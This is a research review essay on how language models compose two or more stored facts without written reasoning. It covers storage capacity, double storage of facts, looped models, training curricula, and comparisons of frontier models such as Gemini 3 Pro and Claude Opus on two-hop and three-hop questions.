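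The bit counts are approximate. On single facts, the models in the main experiment stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter. If 1.6 is their true limit, an estimate close to 2 is too high, and some facts may not have needed a full second copy. Johnston and colleagues also trained probes (simple classifiers) to identify the bridge entity from the models' internal representations. The probes found it no more easily in models that composed than in models that memorised. The study's evidence for double storage therefore comes from how much the models learned and which questions they could answer, not from locating the copies.

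Zhang and colleagues provided better evidence that the copies matter by supplying the missing facts directly to the upper layers. In another version of the experiment, they fed all the single facts into the upper half of the network as if it were the lower half. Accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% when only the second fact was unexposed. But when only the first fact was unexposed, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6%, so the added training disrupted something else the model had learned.

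A similar problem appears in a pretrained language model. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) traced the facts needed for the second hop to layers 20 to 31. When the model answered incorrectly, the bridge entity became available to the second hop only at about layer 28, so the model could use only the facts stored in the last few layers. In a large model, any fact stored in a late enough layer may therefore serve as the usable second copy.

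Looped models reuse the same layers, so they should not need a second copy of a fact. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that looped and ordinary models both store about 2 bits per parameter. Looping therefore does not add storage capacity, which suggests that Kohli and colleagues' looped models succeeded with unexposed facts because they had better access to what they stored. The failures of Fu and colleagues' looped model show that such access is not always enough.

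### Small models trapped in memorisation

Johnston and colleagues also found a setting in which small models memorised two-hop answers even though composing the two facts would have worked better. They reduced the number of relations per person from 17 to 4 but kept the ratio of two-hop to single-fact questions at ten to one. With fewer possible two-hop questions, each one came up more often. Learning the answer to one of them then reduced the training loss 2.5 times as much as learning one fact, compared with about 0.6 times with 17 relations.

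The models filled their limited capacity with two-hop answers and learned little about the single facts. They could not answer any type of question held out of training, and their information content matched what memorising each answer separately would predict. To start composing, a model would have had to learn the single facts, which meant losing some memorised answers and temporarily increasing its loss. Training takes small steps that reduce the loss, so the model kept its memorised answers.

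A larger model might avoid this problem because it has room for both the memorised answers and the single facts. In that case, size would change how the model answers as well as how much it knows, although the experiment did not test this. The problem also depends on frequency, because a model is more likely to memorise a complete two-hop answer when the training data repeats it often relative to the facts behind it.

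### The smallest model that can fill in a knowledge graph

In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Panda and colleagues (2025) studied how large a model has to be to infer missing facts. Their task is harder than a two-hop question because the prompt does not spell out the steps. For example, a model that has learned that A is B's father and B is C's father has to work out that A is C's grandfather, a fact missing from its training data. They trained models on single facts from incomplete knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities joined by labelled relations, and tested the models on 1,000 missing facts with ten possible answers each. They replaced all the names with random codes so that the models could not guess from a surname.

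To measure how complicated a graph is, the researchers defined its graph search entropy:

H(G) = N × (log λ + Hʳ)

N is the number of entities. The other two terms describe a random walk along the links between entities. Log λ measures how unpredictable the next entity is (λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked), and Hʳ measures how unpredictable the relation type is. Suppose each of 1,000 entities has four equally likely links, each to a different entity through a different relation. Each step then involves 2 bits of uncertainty about the entity and 2 about the relation, so the graph search entropy is 1,000 × (2 + 2) = 4,000 bits.

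The best model size rose roughly linearly with this entropy (R² = 0.85), by about 124 parameters per bit, which means a model can reason over about 0.008 bits per parameter. The trend came from artificial graphs, but it also predicted the best size fairly well for FB15K-237, a set of 310,116 real facts.

The 2-bit figure counts the information needed to write down the facts, while the 0.008-bit figure refers to graph search entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is to move around an existing graph. Because these two kinds of bit are not interchangeable, the ratio of 250 between the figures does not mean that reasoning takes 250 times as much capacity as remembering.

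The study's claim about larger models also changed between versions. The first version reported that models above the best size reasoned worse because they memorised too much, and that test loss followed a U-shaped curve as size increased. The current version treats the best size as the smallest that reaches the minimum loss. Larger models can reach it too, though they may overfit if trained for too long. Even in the original results for FB15K-237, accuracy fell only slightly. The study is therefore weak evidence that extra size harms reasoning. It better supports the claim that extra size stops helping once a model is large enough for its data.

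For a given set of training facts, neither a larger model nor longer training raised the best accuracy. Adding more facts from the same graph raised it and also increased the model size that worked best. Including more facts that followed from others also helped, up to a point. Such facts resemble composed examples because they give the result of a chain whose links are also in the training data.

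The artificial graphs have a few heavily connected entities and many sparsely connected ones, much like real data. The published scores average over all the test questions. Separate scores for the two groups would help measure how the number of connections affects inference.

### Longer chains need more examples and more layers

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many composed examples a model needs. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on profiles of invented people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, and the smaller has 250 people and 10 relations.

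Two-hop questions were easy in this setting. After training on 20,000 questions from the larger dataset, or 4,000 from the smaller one, the model answered 99.9% and 99.8% of new questions correctly. For longer chains, the researchers increased the number of training questions until accuracy passed 80%. These are the results for the larger dataset:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Accuracy on new questions |
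|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (smallest number tested) | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100% |

With 1 million four-hop questions instead of 2 million, accuracy was only 6%. Each extra hop multiplied the number of examples needed by about ten, probably because it increased the number of possible combinations of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples.

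Training order also made a large difference. Under a curriculum that began with two-hop questions and added three- and four-hop questions in later stages, the model needed 40,000 three-hop questions instead of 200,000, and 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. The whole four-hop curriculum, including the shorter questions, used about 232,000 examples. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. The researchers found that the model formed the lookups one at a time under the curriculum, but had to form most of them at once in ordinary training. How much a given number of composed examples helps can therefore depend on what the model has already learned.

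Yao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of layers must grow linearly with the number of hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on which person the question names. For a model the size of GPT-2, the denominator is over a million, so the formula gives no useful minimum for two or four hops. In experiments on the smaller dataset, accuracy first passed 90% with three layers for two-hop questions, four for three-hop questions and five for four-hop questions.

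The most direct test of model size used the same data to train GPT-2 models with 124 million to about 770 million parameters. On the smaller dataset, all three sizes needed five times the two-hop budget for three-hop questions and 20 times for four-hop questions. At twice the two-hop budget, three-hop accuracy was 13% for the smallest model and 22% for the largest, which hints at an advantage for larger models, but the larger models were each trained only once.

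However, these models had far more capacity than they needed. The smaller dataset contains 2,500 facts, or about 14,000 bits, while even the smallest model could store more than 200 million bits at the usual rate, so extra room for second copies could not have helped. The experiment is good evidence that size does not replace composed examples when storage is plentiful, but it did not test models that were short of storage.

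### How double storage could make larger models compose better

A language model trained on natural text has much more to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. If composition needs a second copy of each fact, those copies take up capacity that the model could otherwise use for facts it has not yet learned.

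No study has directly tested the following inference. If a second copy of a fact requires both capacity and compositional exposure, a larger model trained on the same text could store second copies of more facts. It would probably acquire them for frequent facts first, because those facts tend to appear in more chains, which increases the training pressure to make them usable. This would parallel how larger models need less exposure to form clean representations of single facts.

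In an invented example with 100,000 facts, two models both learn the most frequent facts first. Any fact a model knows can serve as the first hop, but only a fact with a second copy can serve as the second hop.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known | 45,000 | 95,000 |
| Facts with a second copy | 15,000 | 55,000 |
| Composability, over the facts each model knows | 33% | 58% |
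| Composability, over the 45,000 facts both know | 33% | 100% |

The large model uses the same method as the small model but has stored more facts in a second place, so it looks much better at composition, even on facts that both models know. Better composition and broader coverage would then be partly the same change. Comparing models on shared facts, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, controls for which facts the models can recall but not for which facts they can use as a second hop.

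Extra capacity would not help with a fact that training never puts in a usable form, which fits Karmim and colleagues' finding that larger models did no better on unexposed people. Size may also improve composition for reasons unrelated to storing second copies of facts. Zhang and colleagues trained looped models with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers on the same facts. All four learned to chain exposed facts, but when both facts were unexposed, the 4-layer model reached only about 10% and the deeper models did better. Looped models should need only one copy of each fact, so second copies do not explain that improvement.

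Another possibility is that a larger model finds the bridge sooner. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained models of a fixed size on biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people. In ordinary models, half of the information that was readable at the end had become readable by 65%, 83% and 92% of the way through the layers, respectively. A fuller model therefore retrieved its facts later, which would leave fewer layers for a second hop. If a larger model is less full after learning the same facts, it may have more layers left, and that would be a real improvement in composition. (The delay is not inevitable. In looped models, it almost disappeared when the researchers trained every pass to give the answer.)

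All of these models are small, and their training data is simpler than natural text. Johnston's facts were random and about equally frequent, so his experiment can't show whether models store second copies of frequent facts before rare ones. Real facts also follow patterns (someone born in Liverpool is probably British), so storing a real fact twice may take much less than double the space.

A better test would train models of several sizes on the same text, with some facts appearing thousands of times and others only a few, and with enough facts to test the smaller models' storage capacity. For each fact, researchers would check whether the model can recall it directly, and whether the model's later layers can recall it when given the internal representation of the bridge entity. If larger models answer two-hop questions more accurately only because more of their facts pass the second check,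 the gain comes from having more facts available in the later layers. If they also do better on facts that pass both checks in every model, something else about composition has improved.

Looped models trained on the same text would be a useful comparison, because they should gain less from size if second copies are the main reason larger models do better. Researchers could try a rougher version of this comparison now with Pythia, whose sizes share the same searchable training data, although the larger models' incomplete training could hide part of the effect.

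## Well-known and lesser-known facts in frontier models

Outside researchers can't count how often a fact appears in a closed model's training data, but they can compare the model's two-hop accuracy on well-known and lesser-known facts. Ryan Greenblatt did this in January 2026, as a side experiment in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored far below Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the main set of questions, but the two scored nearly the same on facts Greenblatt judged more prominent.

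### Questions chained through numbers

A typical question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Tesla is the head entity, 86 is the bridge and radon is the answer. A reply counts as wrong if it includes any reasoning before the answer.

Most of the questions start from a fact whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The second fact is then one of three kinds:

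- the element with that atomic number
- the US state that was that number to join the Union
- the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus that number (Miss America, an acting Oscar or a Nobel Prize)

Other two-hop questions use a number to identify a state or an award winner, then ask for a fact about it, such as the motto of the 35th state to join the Union.

The questions use numbers to connect otherwise unrelated facts, which limits shortcuts. Hardly any writer has a reason to link Tesla's death to radon. Greenblatt also designed each type of question so that always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time, and never used the same type of step twice in one question. This rules out loops such as asking for the element that has the atomic number of oxygen. The SOCRATES team searched training documents for the head and answer together. Nobody did this for Greenblatt's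 questions, but a memorised link between such unrelated things seems unlikely. The small model Claude Haiku 3.5 scored very low, which suggests that guessing produces few correct answers.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 (2023) answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

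### What filler tokens do

The filler tokens in this test were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed in the prompt between the question and the answer, so the model still writes no reasoning. Later filler positions can use results computed at earlier ones, but filler adds no layers, so the model still has to find the bridge entity in an early enough layer for the remaining layers to use it.

An earlier post by Greenblatt, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested filler tokens on mathematics problems. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting. When the instructions mentioned upcoming filler but none was included, the score was 46%, so the gain came from the tokens rather than the wording of the instructions. Repeating the problem several times helped by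 a similar amount, but GPT-4 gained nothing from either method.

The same ability appears in many later models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and found that counting from 1 to 100 as filler helped many of them, with the largest gains for Gemini 3 and Claude Opus. But arithmetic requires no facts about entities, so these gains don't show that filler makes facts easier to retrieve.

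Gemini 3 Pro beat Opus 4 by 29 points on two-hop questions, both with and without filler. Filler raised both models' scores by 14 points, so it doesn't explain the gap.

### The comparison on better-known facts

For the side experiment, Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions that seemed to rely on more salient facts (those a model retrieves more readily). The first facts stayed nearly the same, except that Greenblatt dropped the sizes of state legislatures. Greenblatt also removed second facts about award winners, state mottoes, state flowers and numbers of counties, leaving only elements' atomic numbers and the order in which states joined the Union.

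| Model, with filler | All two-hop questions | More salient facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 52% |
| Gap | 29 points | 1 point |

Opus 4 caught up with Gemini 3 Pro on the salient questions, which also require two lookups in sequence. It should have stayed well behind on them if it were simply much worse at chaining two facts. This suggests that both models chain facts about equally well when they can retrieve them readily, and that Gemini retrieves many of the less prominent facts more readily. Greenblatt proposes, with low confidence, that Gemini 3 Pro is much better at "saliently knowing" facts about award winners.

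The frequency of the bridge entity can't easily explain the change. The two sets differ in the second fact, but both use numbers as the bridge, and a number such as 86 is equally common whether the question then asks about an element or an Oscar.

The gap on the less prominent facts must be wider than 29 points, because the main set also contains some salient questions. Of ten two-hop examples that Greenblatt drew at random, only one is salient. If one in ten questions in the whole set were salient, Opus 4 would have scored about 29% on the rest and Gemini about 61%, a gap of 32 points.

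### What else changed between the two sets

Greenblatt judged salience by impression rather than by counting how often each fact appears in text. Lists of Oscar and Nobel winners are common on the web, while few writers outside reference works and state histories mention that a state was the 35th to join the Union. A count in an open corpus such as Dolma might well show that some of the "less salient" facts appear more often than some of the "salient" ones. This check would be easy, and it could turn the experiment from a test of salience into a test of fact frequency.

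The salient set is also simpler in ways unrelated to salience. Award questions require the model to add 1900 to a number before recalling the winner, while the salient questions require no addition. The salient answers are all elements or states, so there are fewer possible answers than with the winners of nine awards. The solved examples in the prompt also changed with the questions. With only two kinds of second fact left, they probably showed Opus 4 more precisely what to do. Any of these differences could have contributed to its 21-point rise.

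Missing facts are another possible cause. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, but the other models' knowledge was not reported separately. If GPT-4 knew both facts for only half of the questions, for example, its 9.7% score would mean a composability of about 19%.

Missing knowledge is less likely to explain the result for Opus 4. Suppose Opus 4 correctly combines the facts in 52% of the pairs it knows, whether or not they are salient, and knows all of the salient pairs. To score only 31% on the main set, it would have to know both facts for just 60% of the questions. That would be surprisingly poor for a model from the same series as Opus 4.5. So Opus 4 probably knew most of the award winners when asked directly but failed to retrieve them in the middle of a chain.

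### How reliable Gemini's scores are

The near-tie is partly due to Gemini's fall from 60% to 53%. If Gemini had stayed at 60%, the gap would have narrowed to 8 points instead of 1. Salient facts should make questions easier, so the fall needs a separate explanation.

A small difference may be noise. With 300 questions in each set, for example, a 7-point difference would be within the margin of error, while a 21-point rise would be far outside it.

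Gemini's results are also uncertain because its written reasoning could not be switched off. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the reply, limited the reply to 20 tokens and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. The scores could understate Gemini's ability, since a response with reasoning was marked wrong even if its answer was correct. They could also overstate it if the model reasoned out of sight. Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate for that reason at a little under 10%. Gemini also scored near chance on four-hop questions, which is evidence against hidden reasoning because such reasoning would make those questions much easier.

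Greenblatt thought it unlikely that the new examples in the prompt had just disrupted Gemini's performance, but the results in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* make this explanation harder to dismiss. On arithmetic problems, adding filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with both. If a harmless change to the prompt can lower Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 21 points, a 7-point fall is weak evidence about its knowledge of elements and states. Its true score on the salient facts may be higher, in which case part of the gap remains.

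Another possibility is that the facts classed as salient are not more salient to Gemini. Greenblatt published ten three-hop questions that Gemini got right and ten that it got wrong, and saw no very strong pattern. Eight of the ten it got right involve an award winner, compared with five of the ten it got wrong. The other five failures all ask for a state's flower, motto or number of counties. This fits the idea that Gemini is particularly good with award winners, in which case removing them would make the test harder for it.

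Four of the five awards questions that Gemini fails identify the Oscars by the number of the ceremony, such as "the 17th Academy Awards", and none of the questions it succeeds on do. Texts presumably give the year more often, so Gemini may readily recall the winner from the year but not from the number. With only twenty questions, though, a pattern found by looking through them could easily be chance.

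### Where well-known facts are not enough

Another experiment in the same post suggests that salience may not fully explain the difference between the Claude and Gemini models. It was based on a 2023 forecasting question by Leo Gao, who expected models to keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. He asked whether a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in 128 of 128 attempts. A harder version asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did.

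Greenblatt then built larger sets of both kinds.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numerical facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two numerical facts and name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

(Opus 4.5 saw each problem five times, and Gemini had filler.)

The models were almost equal at retrieving two facts and adding them, but when they also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, the gap grew from 3 points to 29. Greenblatt considered the atomic numbers of elements salient, and both models were good at the first part of the task. The harder set has no atomic numbers among the facts to be added, but Opus 4.5 did about equally well with and without them. Lack of prominence is therefore a poor explanation for the gap.

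A likelier explanation is that the model finishes the sum too late. It can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it can only look up the element after adding them, and few layers may remain by then. Gemini may finish the first steps sooner, have more layers or be better at using a number it hasn't written down. The comparison uses Opus 4.5, which does worse than Opus 4 on ordinary two-hop questions, so Opus 4 might have shown a smaller gap on the larger set. But Opus 4 also failed all 128 attempts at Gao's harder question.

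These models can chain facts. When the prompt included tables of every fact needed and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. With this prompt, it could match strings without recalling anything, much like the models in *ImplicitHop*.

Newer models are not always better at two-hop recall. Opus 4.5 came out after Opus 4 and is better at mathematics without written reasoning, but it did worse on two-hop facts. It scored 99.7% on single facts, so missing knowledge can't be the reason. One commenter on the post noted that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much and may be a smaller model, though price is weak evidence of size. If it is smaller, its result would fit the idea that smaller models have fewer of their facts available in the right layers.

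### Facts that models store but can't recall

A larger study supports the salience explanation's assumption that a model can store a lesser-known fact and still have trouble recalling it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured storage and recall separately.

In the storage test, the model received the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, and either continued the text or answered an added question about the answer. A fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task. In the recall test, the model answered four questions without the passage, two for each direction of the fact, and had to pass all four.

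GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning. In the strongest models, storage differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, with popularity measured by visits to the Wikipedia page. The difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

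This makes salience measurable. When a model must answer a two-hop question without writing out its reasoning, a fact it can recall only after such reasoning is almost useless. Obscure facts would therefore hurt latent composition even in a model that has stored nearly all of them. Testing facts one at a time could miss this problem if the model is allowed to reason during the test, or if the wording happens to match its training text.

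Calderon and colleagues also found that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. So Gemini's apparent ease with award winners could come from its training data or later training as much as from its size.

The recall test is strict, since a model that answers three of the four questions still fails. Some failures also come from the direction of the question, because models were worse at naming the subject from the object than the object from the subject. The team set Gemini 3's reasoning allowance to zero to switch reasoning off, but Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro does not support this. If some reasoning continued, Gemini's recall problem is worse than measured. The study covers only single facts, so the consequence for two-hop questions is an inference.

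### Popular and obscure people as bridges

Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, come closer to varying the popularity of the bridge itself. Each question describes an unnamed person, who is the bridge, by one fact, and the model must choose another fact about the same person from several options. Maharjan and Liu ranked Wikipedia entities by a mix of page views, number of references and article length, then compared the top 10% with the bottom 10% of those whose articles were long enough to use. To make guessing harder, they matched the wrong options by gender and period.

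GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing before choosing, so these are not latent scores.

| Field | GPT-5.4, popular | GPT-5.4, obscure | Sonnet 4.6, popular | Sonnet 4.6, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 92% | 77% | 96% | 81% |
| Tennis players | 87% | 78% | 88% | 79% |
| Actors | 95% | 57% | 99% | 62% |

Both models did worse on obscure entities than on popular ones in every field, and the gap was by far the largest for actors. As a control, Maharjan and Liu put the name back into the question. With the name, Sonnet's accuracy was about 78% for obscure actors, up 17 points, and above 98% for popular entities. So of the 37 points between popular and obscure actors, roughly 20 remained when the question gave the name, and the other 17 came from having to work out who the actor was.

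Obscurity therefore hurts both hops. The control doesn't fully separate missing facts from failed composition, because it never tests whether the model can name the actor from the description. The model may never have learned the facts behind some descriptions of obscure actors, so it could fail the first hop for lack of knowledge.

Two smaller models also answered without written reasoning, and their results don't follow the same pattern. Without reasoning, Llama 3 8B did slightly better on obscure entities in all three fields, scoring 38% to 47% on them and 33% to 43% on popular ones. With reasoning, it did better on popular entities by 3 to 21 points. Qwen 3 8B did better on popular entities in technology and acting but on obscure ones in tennis, with or without reasoning.

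One explanation is that reasoning lets a model write down the name, as Maharjan and Liu saw in some of the frontier models' reasoning. That helps most when the person is famous and the model knows a lot about them. Without that step, Llama may seldom have identified anyone, so fame would have made little difference. The result is not evidence that popularity is irrelevant to latent composition in stronger models, but the large effects in the table can't be assumed to apply to latent composition.

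### Longer chains in newer models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow much longer chains without written reasoning than these models could. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 30% of its attempts.

Astra's accuracy dropped as the same question got longer. It fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the last national capital on the way down the Danube, and to 62% when it also described the Danube as the longest river through the German city of Ulm. Replacing "Ulm" with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" lowered accuracy by another 42 points, to 20%, even though Einstein's birthplace is well known and a model as strong as Astra surely knows it. These figures come from repeated attempts at variants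 of one question, so they don't establish a general rate.
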